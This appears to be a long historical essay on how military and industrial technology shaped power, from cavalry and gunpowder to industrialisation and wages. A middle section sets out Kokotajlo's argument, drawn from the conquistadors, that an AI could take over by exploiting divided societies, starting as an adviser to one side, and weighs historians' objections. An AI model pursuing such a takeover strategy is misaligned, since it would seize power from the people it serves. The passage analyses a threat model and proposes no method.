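Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, objected to how the team gathered its data. Research assistants, most without training in the relevant region, had done most of the coding, and the files listed no expert who had checked the data for 63% of the societies. For one part of China, 110 entries on religion came from 16 separate observations, which the assistants had copied from one period to the next. In *they call it coding errors*, Turchin pointed to a similar flaw in a rival database that Slingerland and colleagues work on, where a single "yes" covers nine centuries of Chinese religion, including a period with no relevant records.

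Most of these faults need not apply to the 2022 paper, because armour leaves clearer traces than belief does and the paper used a standard statistical method to fill gaps in its data, but two of them partly do. For its general measure of weaponry, the team recorded a weapon as absent whenever it had no evidence that a society used it. Large literate states leave more evidence, so they may look better armed than small societies when they were not. The data on iron and cavalry came from separate maps and may not have this problem.

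The other fault is that conquest can make a single cavalry empire look like several separate successes for cavalry. Beheim and colleagues noticed that Seshat gives a conquered region the size of its conqueror. The recorded population of three regions, including the Deccan in India, jumped from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. The 2022 paper also follows whichever state held each area, though its model makes some allowance for neighbouring regions and related languages.

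Turchin and colleagues call their causal conclusions provisional. Iron and riding spread so closely together that the model could not separate their effects, although the dates of the large empires match the spread of riding more closely. Something the researchers did not measure may also have spread along the same routes. Mounted warfare began only once, so its spread across Eurasia is closer to a single case than to dozens of independent ones. Other quantitative work is not much of a check either. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this field, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on the Seshat database.

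The Americas partly test the theory, because horses arrived there late and from outside. Without them, the Aztecs moved troops and supplies on foot and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. The Incas, who had llamas to carry loads, built the only very large empire in the Americas. After Spaniards brought horses, the Comanches dominated the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth century, until the United States overran them in the nineteenth. These cases fit the theory, but there are few of them, and Turchin and colleagues chose them after seeing their results.

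### Gunpowder and the price of war

Cannon spread in Europe after 1400, and walls that had once held out for a year could fall in hours. Italian engineers responded by designing low earth ramparts faced with brick, which could withstand cannon fire. Without these defences, the larger kingdoms might have absorbed the smaller ones. Even after winning a battle, a commander had to take one fortress after another. Roger Boyle, a British soldier writing in the 1670s, expected "20 sieges for one battell".

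The historians Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker called these changes a military revolution. Roberts emphasised drill and the growth of armies, and Parker the new fortresses. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, describe the cost of these changes. Soldiers with firearms needed training, so rulers began to keep them in service all year. Permanent navies needed dockyards and stores. In the eighteenth century, even one of the English navy's smaller ships cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies. Rulers regularly spent 80% or more of their budgets on war.

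The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this expense created the modern state. A ruler who could not pay for war lost territory to one who could. To raise the money, rulers had to tax more people more heavily, which required officials and records and often meant overriding the nobles who had collected taxes for themselves. Governments kept much of this administration after the wars ended.

Gennaioli and Voth point out that this account does not easily fit medieval Europe or pre-colonial Bali, where constant war did not produce strong central states. They propose that war strengthens states only when winning depends on money.

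Suppose two rulers each collect 100 in taxes, and the winner of a war between them will take both revenues. One of them can spend 30 on a reform that raises his own revenue to 140. If each side has an even chance of winning whatever it spends, the reform is a bad investment. He can expect 100 without it (half of 200) but only 90 with it (half of 240, less the 30), because his enemy is as likely as he is to end up with the extra revenue. If the chance of winning is instead proportional to revenue, the reform gives him a 140 in 240 chance of winning 240. His expected revenue is then 140, or 110 after the cost, compared with 100 without the reform. But if powerful nobles resist and the reform costs 60, he can expect only 80 and does better to leave things alone. When revenue decides wars, the threat of war should therefore make united countries stronger and lead divided ones to give up on reform.

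Europe did diverge in this way. In 1500 the English government collected the equivalent of about 1.5 days' urban wages per person each year, and by 1780 it collected 15.5. In the Ottoman Empire the figure fell slightly, from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbours divided it up. Armed forces, including navies, diverged in the same way.

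| State | Men in 1550 | Men in 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 66,000 | 188,000 |
| France | 57,000 | 268,000 |
| Spain | 163,000 | 126,000 |
| Austria | 9,000 | 253,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140,000 | 150,000 |

To test whether money won battles, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 of them, about 250 of which had the figures they needed. A typical increase in the richer side's revenue advantage raised its chance of victory from 54.5% to 62.8%. A larger population made no consistent difference. They also report that money mattered almost 50% more after 1650 than before, but only 38 of the battles took place before 1650, and the estimates for the two periods are so imprecise that there may have been no change. They call the later effect highly significant, though in their table it meets only the loosest conventional threshold.

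The evidence on taxation is somewhat better. After 1650, tax pressure fell in a third of the fifty-year periods for divided states, compared with an eighth of those for more united states. These results come from 53 observations of a small group of countries. They fit the model, but they would also fit other explanations for the decline of Poland or Spain.

Inside the successful states, central governments gained power at the expense of regional lords, but rulers did not always gain more personal power. Gennaioli and Voth note that stronger taxation often came with stronger limits on the ruler, since people resist a central tax less if they have some control over how the government spends it. Bigger armies also kept rulers dependent on large numbers of soldiers and taxpayers.

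### Why guns did not unite Europe

In Asia, gunpowder coincided with large empires. The Ottomans, the Safavids in Iran and the Mughals in India all used cannon and muskets, though cavalry still did much of their fighting. Europe consolidated too, but into several rivals, none of which could defeat all the others. The largest gunpowder empires that Europeans built were overseas. By Turchin and colleagues' dating, these arose three to four centuries after effective guns, a delay similar to the one between cavalry and the empires that followed it.

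In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman compares Europe to a tournament, mainly to explain why its guns improved. European rulers fought each other constantly with similar weapons and copied each other's improvements. China's emperors faced fewer rivals of comparable size, and for long periods their main enemies were steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were of limited use, so they had less reason to keep improving guns. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel examines why Europe was divided to begin with. No one ruled most of Europe again after the Roman Empire fell, while China reunified repeatedly. Scheidel attributes this difference partly to China's exposure to the steppe and partly to weak taxation and strong local powers in medieval Europe.

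Europe had therefore been divided for nearly a thousand years when cannon arrived. Guns made competing more expensive, and the new fortresses made the remaining competitors hard to eliminate. How the same weapon affected the number of states depended on how many already existed and how well each could defend itself.

### Mexico and Peru

Outside Europe, a few hundred men sometimes took over empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and in 1521 took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of 150,000 to 300,000 people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. In the decade before Cortés landed, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean.

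Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in 2020 that these conquests are precedents for a takeover by AI. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he was answering an overly simple model in which anyone who wants to rule the world must first be stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources and received little help from home. He thought their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, since steel armour did not make a man invincible and gunpowder was scarce. They also had more experience than the people they attacked, who had never met such an enemy. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades.

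Kokotajlo supports this with a thought experiment in which Cortés gives his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts that the warriors would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that diplomacy and strategy made the difference. An AI might similarly need only good software and good judgement of people, and might start as an adviser to one side in a human conflict.

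Many historians give less credit to the Spaniards' skill. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the outcome largely to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, between Cortés's retreat from the city and his final siege. Most of the besieging army were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the throne. The popular version also relies heavily on the conquerors' writings. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war. Many of the writers hoped for rewards from the Crown.

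Kokotajlo answers the disease objection partly with arithmetic. If a small force can conquer a region with 10,000 times its strength, and disease removes at most 90% of that strength, the ratio is still 1,000 to one. A critic objected that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, and so loses far more than 90% of its power. But the 90% figure covers roughly a century of epidemics, most of which came after Tenochtitlan fell. The early outbreaks mattered more for whom they killed, and when, than for how many. Kokotajlo also points out that disease did little to help Albuquerque, and after reading several histories he said his overall opinion had not changed.

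His claim that the technological lead was modest is harder to defend. Aztec soldiers fought on foot with stone-bladed swords. The Spaniards brought iron, cavalry and gunpowder together, while Eurasian armies had taken more than two thousand years to adapt to them one at a time. The Incas learned to fight horsemen and used captured horses and weapons in their revolt of 1536, but by then the Spaniards held the Inca capital. In the Indian Ocean, where the lead was modest, the Portuguese won ports and control of sea routes but did not conquer the large land empires.

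Hawaii comes close to Kokotajlo's thought experiment but suggests the opposite conclusion, that local people could exploit foreign weapons without foreign cunning. Soon after Western weapons reached the islands in the late eighteenth century, Kamehameha, who ruled one of at least four chiefdoms, used them to take control of the whole archipelago. The comparison is loose, because he had far more than 500 warriors and much less to conquer than Cortés did.

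Kokotajlo is right that the attackers did not have to be stronger than everyone else combined. They could recruit most of their strength from the societies they conquered because those societies were already divided. They also took control of existing rulers and tribute systems. Where there was no emperor to capture, conquest was much slower. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

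The conquerors did not keep what they had won. The Spanish Crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and royal forces defeated and executed his brother Gonzalo in 1548. The Crown's gain was also limited in the long run. Despite the silver of Mexico and Peru, Spain never raised much tax from its European territories outside Castile, and it fell behind Britain and France.

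## Industry and power between states, 1760 to 1945

In 1750 most of the world's manufacturing took place in Asia, in households and small workshops. By 1900 most of it took place in Europe and the United States, increasingly in coal-powered factories. The economic historian Paul Bairoch published the best-known estimates of this shift in 1982. The percentages below come from a history textbook page, Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, for the years up to 1900, and from Bairoch's series for 1913.

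| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

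China's share of world manufacturing in 1750 was larger than any that Britain later reached. But China also had close to a third of the world's people, so its output per person was ordinary for the time. In 1880 Britain produced 23% of the world's manufactures with about 2.5% of the world's population, and no earlier country had come near that share relative to its population.

China's share of world manufacturing fell by four fifths between 1750 and 1900, mainly because other countries produced so much more. Bairoch also estimated manufacturing per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. According to the table in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1900, while Britain rose from 10 to 100. China's population nearly doubled over that period, so its total output probably fell by less than a third.

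The textbook calls these data "far from perfect", and the early figures are the weakest. Nobody counted the cloth that Chinese families wove at home in 1750, so historians estimate it from population and assumptions about how much people used. Later research by Stephen Broadberry and others puts Chinese income per person at less than half of Britain's by 1750, which is hard to reconcile with Bairoch's figures of 8 for China and 10 for Britain. If China produced only half as much as Bairoch thought, its share in 1750 would drop to about 20%, and Britain's would rise from 1.9% to 2.3%. Britain's share would still have grown about tenfold by 1880, so even an error this large would not change the main trend.

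### Steamships, quinine and rifles

In *Power over Peoples*, the historian Daniel Headrick asks when superior technology gave Western countries power over other peoples and when it didn't. According to a review in Connections, he considers steam power, medicine and weapons the three most important industrial advantages. Headrick calls them "necessary but not sufficient".

Sailing warships could bombard a port, but they struggled to go up a river against the current. Steamboats could go upriver, and with a few small cannon they became gunboats. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), the British used the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that needed only about six feet of water and could tow larger ships. In July 1842 a British fleet went up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried the tax grain that fed Beijing. The Chinese government accepted Britain's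 terms the following month.

Malaria had kept most Europeans out of the African interior. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger lost about a third of its roughly 150 Europeans, most of them to fever. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the same river, gave his crew quinine every day, and lost nobody. Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building* dates the preventive use of quinine from about 1850.

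According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, the British army of the 1830s still used a musket much like the one it had carried at Blenheim in 1704. Rifled barrels then made guns more accurate, and breech-loaders, which are loaded from the rear, made them faster to fire. CCCOnline's *Technology*, another textbook chapter, says a soldier with a modern rifle could fire accurately at almost half a mile. The Maxim machine gun of the 1880s used its own recoil to load the next cartridge and fired about 500 rounds a minute.

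By a rough calculation, a soldier attacking on foot at three metres a second needs about four and a half minutes to cover half a mile. In that time, a defender with a magazine rifle of the 1890s, firing ten times a minute, gets about 45 shots at him. A defender with a musket that was accurate to 100 metres and took 20 seconds to load would have had one or two, as the attacker crossed the last 100 metres.

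### Omdurman and Adwa

The result of the battle of Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, was close to this calculation. General Herbert Kitchener commanded about 26,000 men, two thirds of them Egyptian and Sudanese, with 20 machine guns on land and more on his ten gunboats. About 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled Sudan since 1885, attacked him across open ground. Most of them carried spears, swords or old firearms. About 11,000 Mahdist soldiers died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side, a ratio of roughly 230 to one.

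Kitchener's army had also relied on industry to reach the battlefield. His engineers had built a railway across about 230 miles of desert to bypass a long bend in the Nile, and it carried supplies and gunboats in sections. The whole campaign cost about £2.4 million, a small sum for a state as rich as Britain, and half of that went on railways.

Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian force at Adwa on 1 March 1896. The Italian side had modern rifles and artillery, but its roughly 17,000 soldiers faced perhaps 100,000 Ethiopians. The Italian columns lost contact with each other in the mountains, partly because of bad maps. Around 6,000 of their men died, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

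The emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and cannon from European dealers and governments, including Italy's. *Imperialism and War Technology* says Europeans were careful to keep the new weapons from Africans and Asians, but this failed badly when they competed for Menelik's friendship. His army also outnumbered the Italians about six to one, while the Mahdists had only two men for each of Kitchener's.

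Ethiopia under Menelik could buy modern weapons but could not make them. When Italy invaded again in 1935, it brought mustard gas and hundreds of aircraft, and took the capital within eight months. A country that relies on imports can catch up in one generation of weapons and still be far behind in the next.

Headrick saw conquest becoming harder even before Adwa. As the blog Restating the Obvious (2017) summarises him, Britain had taken India with little effort, but the French soon afterwards needed a great deal of it to take Algeria. Technology also works only in particular places. Gunboats were little use in the mountains of Afghanistan, where British invasions in 1839 and 1878 failed to establish lasting control.

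By one widely cited estimate, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. The 1914 figure must include the Americas, most of which were independent countries by then, so it measures the spread of people and governments of European origin as well as colonial rule. Even so, nearly all of Africa came under European rule in little more than thirty years. Britain alone ruled about a quarter of the world's population and ran most of the world's undersea telegraph cables.

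### How followers caught up with Britain

Britain overtook China in manufacturing only around 1860, and the United States overtook Britain before 1900. The British government had tried to stop other countries from copying its industry by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the design of its machines, left for the United States in 1789 and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

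Bairoch's figures for industrial output per person give a rough measure of how far other countries lagged behind Britain. In 1880 the United States was at the level Britain had reached in about 1840, and Germany was at Britain's 1830 level. By 1913 Germany had cut its lag from fifty years to about thirty-five, and the United States had passed Britain, by 126 to 115 on Bairoch's index.

Japan started later and much further behind. After reformers took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor, the government hired foreign engineers, sent officials abroad to study, and built schools and railways. According to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), Japan took under fifteen years to go from exporting mostly raw products to specialising in manufactured exports.

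Many countries wanted to copy the West, so that ambition alone cannot explain Japan's success. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that people first needed technical knowledge written in a language they could read. The Japanese government paid for a huge programme of translation and technical writing. If access to this knowledge mattered, Japan should have gained most in the industries where Western manuals were most useful, and only after those manuals were available in Japanese.

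Juhász and colleagues found that countries and colonies around the world with access to written technical knowledge shifted towards the industries that could use it, while other regions did not. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that productivity in Japan began to grow faster in these industries only once the government had made as much technical knowledge available as Germany had in 1870.

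Comparing industries helps to rule out, as the explanation, reforms that would have helped all of them equally. It is less helpful for ruling out policies that particularly favoured mechanised industry, such as importing machines or hiring foreign engineers. Some historians also stress a change of outlook among Japan's rulers, because China faced similar Western pressure but began comparable reforms decades later. Translation may have been one result of that change.

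Japan became a military power before it became a large industrial one. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, although in 1900 it produced only 2.4% of the world's manufactures, compared with China's 6.2% and Russia's 8.8%. Japan had bought all six of its battleships from British shipyards, and Russia had to supply its army over a single-track railway thousands of miles long. Japan acquired an effective navy within a generation, but its share of world manufacturing was still only 2.7% in 1913.

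### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, who studied Russian electrification with Dafoe, turned this kind of evidence into a general theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In an interview with the research institute ECIPE (2025), he said that he had studied the earlier industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that they did not fit the standard account, which he calls the leading-sector theory. According to this theory, a country rises by dominating invention in a new, fast-growing industry.

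Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. This takes decades, so an early monopoly is worth less than it seems. It also requires many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the schools and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss his three main cases in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies to their criticisms.

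Britain led the first Industrial Revolution because it used machinery in many industries, not because it monopolised cotton or steam engines. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working people, and associations connected engineers with scientists and businessmen.

The second case compares the United States with Germany in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the best chemists and led the world in synthetic dyes. American firms spread the use of machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. The same kinds of lathe and milling machine could make rifles, sewing machines or bicycles, so a mechanic who had learned to use them in one industry could move to another. The United States became the productivity leader.

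Ding's third case is Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and other new industries. It never did, and Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers in the American economy. The case counts against the leading-sector theory because Japan had what a rising power needs according to that theory.

Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan had too few people to overtake the United States anyway. With half the population, it would have needed twice the income per person. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85% of American income per person and 71% of total American output. These two figures can't use the same prices, because with half the population and 85% of the income per person, Japan's economy would have been a little over 40% the size of the American one. The 71% probably reflects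 the very high value of the yen. Kang's point about total size still holds, though Ding can still say that Japan fell short in productivity, which is what his theory tries to explain.

Population matters in the second case too. By Bairoch's estimates, American manufacturing output grew from about a third of Britain's in 1860 to more than double in 1913, a relative gain of 6.5 times. Relative to Britain's, American output per person rose 3.3 times and American population roughly doubled. Ding's theory addresses the rise in output per person, while immigration, high birth rates and plentiful land explain much of the relative population growth.

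Wei and Solingen object that Ding does not specify in advance which schools or training systems will work, so a historian may call a country's skill infrastructure good because the country succeeded. Ding concedes this, and says that the form of training changed from evening lectures to university degrees while its function stayed the same. A test across a larger group of countries links training in software engineering to the spread of computers, which makes the theory less dependent on three chosen cases. But causation may also run the other way, because countries that use a technology widely have more reason to train engineers in it.

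Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, and that the theory leaves out politics. Ding answers the first point with research that counts how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. On the second, he largely agrees that political fights over training deserve more study. He suggests that governments neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread thinly, whereas support for a single industry creates obvious winners who will lobby for it.

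Ding's claim is limited to economic leadership, and he told ECIPE that the book does not fully explain even Britain's rise. Wei and Solingen add that the countries that spread technology best do not always become dominant powers, and they ask whether wars speed up diffusion. The American case suggests why economic leadership and military power should be treated as separate questions. The United States had the world's largest manufacturing industry by 1900 but kept a small army until 1917.

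### Railways and the outbreak of war in 1914

European generals had learned to value industry well before 1914. In the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, which a CUNY textbook calls the first major war of the industrial age, Russia fielded a large army but lost to better-equipped opponents. Prussia used railways to gather its armies quickly against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and won both wars. France and Germany then competed to build more lines towards their common border.

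By 1914 the large armies of continental Europe consisted mostly of reservists, who had to leave their jobs, collect their equipment and travel to the frontier. An army that finished mobilising first could attack while its opponent was still assembling. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia finished its slower mobilisation, and then move its troops east by rail. German mobilisation therefore led directly to an invasion of Belgium and France. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on 1 August.

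Taylor (1969) concluded in *War by Timetable* that the First World War had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, no government wanted a general war, but none could halt its mobilisation without leaving itself defenceless. The strongest evidence comes from 1 August 1914, when the German emperor briefly hoped that Britain would keep France out of the war and asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that this was impossible because the plans had taken a year to prepare.

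But the head of the army's railway division, Hermann von Staab, later insisted that his staff could have turned most of the trains around. Even if Moltke was right, Germany's only up-to-date plan was a westward attack because its generals had chosen to stop updating the alternative in 1913. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* gives another reply to Taylor, that Europe's alliances caused the war and railways were the catalyst. Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992) likewise argues that railways quickened the competition between France and Germany without leading directly to war.

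Other scholars attribute the First World War to the changing balance of power. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising country approaches the strength of the dominant one. Germany passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1900 and 1913 and built a large battle fleet to challenge it at sea. In a related theory, the country that fears decline starts the war. German generals worried that Russia's army programme and its new railways, partly funded by French loans, would make their war plan unworkable by about 1917, so if war was coming, they wanted it soon.

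The second theory explains the timing better, but Germany's generals were worried about how quickly Russia's very large army could reach the frontier, not about Russia's share of manufacturing. That share fell slightly between 1900 and 1913, and Russia's manufacturing output per person was still less than a quarter of Germany's. A railway can speed up an army's deployment within a few years, even if the wider economy remains far behind.

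Neither theory explains why the United States overtook Britain without a war. The two countries disputed borders and canals, but Britain gave way in most of these disputes. Historians disagree about how far anyone intended a general war in 1914. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer blamed the ambitions of Germany's leaders, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments. The crisis began with a murder in Sarajevo and a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, neither of which was in a position to dominate Europe.

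### Why the First World War lasted four years

Railways gave an advantage to whoever had planned the first attack, but afterwards they mostly helped defenders. An attacking army that broke through had to advance on foot over ground its own artillery had ruined, while the defenders could bring up fresh troops by train and close the gap. Machine guns and barbed wire increased the attackers' losses, and factories replaced the shells and rifles armies used up. Before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in a week.

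The two sides' factories were also more evenly matched than the outcome suggests. The Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, mobilised about 26 million soldiers to the Allies' 41 million, but they produced more artillery, about 82,000 guns to 60,000, and nearly as many rifles. The Allies were far ahead in newer weapons, with 2.6 times as many aircraft and almost 9,000 tanks to Germany's 100, most of them built late in the war.

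*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) explains how the strain of the First World War broke poorer economies first. When factories turned to weapons, they had less to sell to peasants, who then sold less food to the towns. Russia collapsed first, followed by Austria-Hungary and then Germany. Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person in 1913 puts them in the same order, at 20, 32 and 85. Italy was an exception, because it scored lower than Austria-Hungary but survived, with British coal and other supplies from its allies.

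### Output and victory in the Second World War

The standard economic explanation for the Allied victory in the Second World War is that the Allies could produce more. Harrison supports this explanation only for the later years of the war. He groups the great powers by their alliances in 1942 and compares the two sides' gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what they produced. He counts the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France as Allies, and Germany, Italy and Japan as Axis powers, adjusting for countries that changed sides.

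| Date | Allied GDP for each unit of Axis GDP |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 |
| 1941 | 2.0 |
| 1944 | 3.3 |

These ratios overstate the odds Germany faced at the start of the war. In 1939 its enemies among the great powers were Britain and France, whose combined GDP, without their colonies, was 70% of that of Germany, Italy and Japan. The balance turned heavily against the Axis because Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Predicting the war's outcome from GDP in 1939 would have required correctly guessing which countries would fight.

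Germany and Japan won most of the early campaigns through surprise, speed and better-trained forces. Harrison thinks these advantages almost decided the war. The Axis still lost, partly because Britain and the Soviet Union held out long enough for the Allies to convert their economies to war production. American production of munitions rose from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $42 billion in 1944, in constant prices. According to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*, the whole American economy grew by 72% between 1940 and 1945. From 1942 to 1944, the Allies produced at least two and a half times as many rifles and combat aircraft as the Axis, and five times as many tanks.

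On the eastern front, economic size explains much less. The Soviet and German economies were about equal in size before the war, and the invasion gave Germany a substantial advantage. The Soviet government made up for this by moving an extra 44% of national output from civilian to military use in two years, a larger shift than any other great power managed in so short a time. It relied on coercion, rationing, forced food deliveries and patriotism, as well as American and British aid.

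China is another case where total output may be a poor guide to military strength. In 1938 its economy was larger than that of the whole Japanese empire, but output per person was very low, and much of the economy disintegrated after Japan invaded. Japan still could not conquer all of China or make much use of the parts it held.

Conquerors gained most from occupying industrial countries. According to Harrison, Germany extracted 30 to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the farming regions of eastern Europe. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to get food, but it got as much food from France alone as from all the Soviet territory it occupied. Grain had been easy for early rulers to take, but an industrial economy with railways, companies and tax records was even easier for an occupying army to exploit. The comparison is imperfect because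 fighting and German brutality had also devastated the east.

All of this production depended on people. In 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million soldiers, probably over a third of the men who had been of working age before the war. They also needed millions of workers at home to arm and feed those soldiers.

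## Industry and power inside states, 1780 to 1945

In 1800 fewer than one man in ten in Britain could vote, and Parliament had just banned unions. By 1944 British workers had a good deal of power. Nearly every adult could vote, and the former head of the country's largest trade union was the government minister in charge of labour supply. Britain industrialised between those dates, but its factories at first strengthened the people who owned them.

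### Spinners and weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), weavers prospered at first, because yarn was suddenly cheap and only hand weavers could turn it into cloth. Families wove at home, chose their own hours and sold their cloth to merchants. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week.

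Then weavers' average wage fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its purchasing power fell by more than half. Factory wages stayed near 120 pence. Factory owners were starting to install power looms, which required less skill, so they could hire women and children, who cost less and were less able to resist. Owners agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left a nearby mill, while the law punished workers for making agreements of their own.

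The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind.

But the power loom cannot have caused all of that distress. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 hand weavers, yet by 1815 average pay in the cotton industry was a quarter lower than in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn and the good years had attracted tens of thousands of newcomers, so part of the fall in pay probably came from too many weavers competing for the same work.

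### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker across the whole British economy rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which measure what pay can buy, rose by only 12%. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20% over the same period. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

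Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. The new technology required machines, and each new job in a growing town also required housing and roads. Employers could not easily substitute extra workers for these, so the owners of capital could charge more for it. Workers saved almost nothing, while landlords saved about 14% of their rents and capitalists about 20% of their profits. Saving therefore rose as income moved to capitalists. By Allen's formula, this shift alone would have raised investment from 7.5% of national income in 1780 to 9.3% in 1840. Around the middle of the century, the stock of capital caught up with the technology and wages began to rise with output, which in Allen's model happens without unions or votes.

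*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) repeated the comparison with better estimates of national income. It found that output per worker rose by 43.9% between 1770 and 1840, and real wages by 27.1%. If we start in 1780, as Allen did, the figures are 38% and 21%, so wages still grew more slowly than output per worker, but the gap was smaller than Allen found.

Crafts also disputes Allen's finding that the share of national income going to wages fell. To calculate this share, he adjusts wages for the price of everything Britain produced, where Allen had to use the price of what workers bought. The two prices moved apart because Britain was producing ever cheaper cotton cloth, much of it for export, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. The calculation is

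wage share in 1840 = wage share in 1800 × (growth of wages ÷ growth of output per worker).

Wages made up 55.8% of Britain's national income in 1800. Output per worker grew by 26% between 1800 and 1840. Adjusted for the prices of the goods Britain produced, wages grew by 34%, so their share of income rose to 59.2%. Adjusted instead for the prices of what workers bought, wages grew by only 16%, and their share appears to fall to about 51%. The choice of prices therefore accounts for most of the gap between 59.2% and Allen's figure of 49%.

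| Share of British national income, Crafts's estimates (%) | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Land rents | 21.8 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Profits | 17.2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 31.3 |

By these estimates, capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landowners. That matters for the politics of the period, but it didn't help workers whose wages had kept up with the price of cotton cloth but not with the price of bread. Crafts's correction makes the pause in the growth of living standards shorter and milder but doesn't remove it. Other economists dispute even this milder pause. Gregory Clark's wage series, for example, shows real wages rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though both Allen and Crafts consider it less reliable.

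Crafts thinks the period is a poor template for AI, or for any technology that raises productivity quickly at workers' expense, because productivity grew so slowly. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830, and 0.41 in the 1850s and 1860s. Population was also growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770. In earlier centuries such growth would have pushed wages down by about a quarter, so by that standard even a small rise was a good result. A technology that spread within a decade through a country with a stable population could affect wages quite differently.

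### Unions, law and the direction of invention

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that wages stagnated, but they give politics a larger role in ending the stagnation. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that workers share in the gains from a technology if it increases employers' demand for their labor and the workers have enough power to claim a share.

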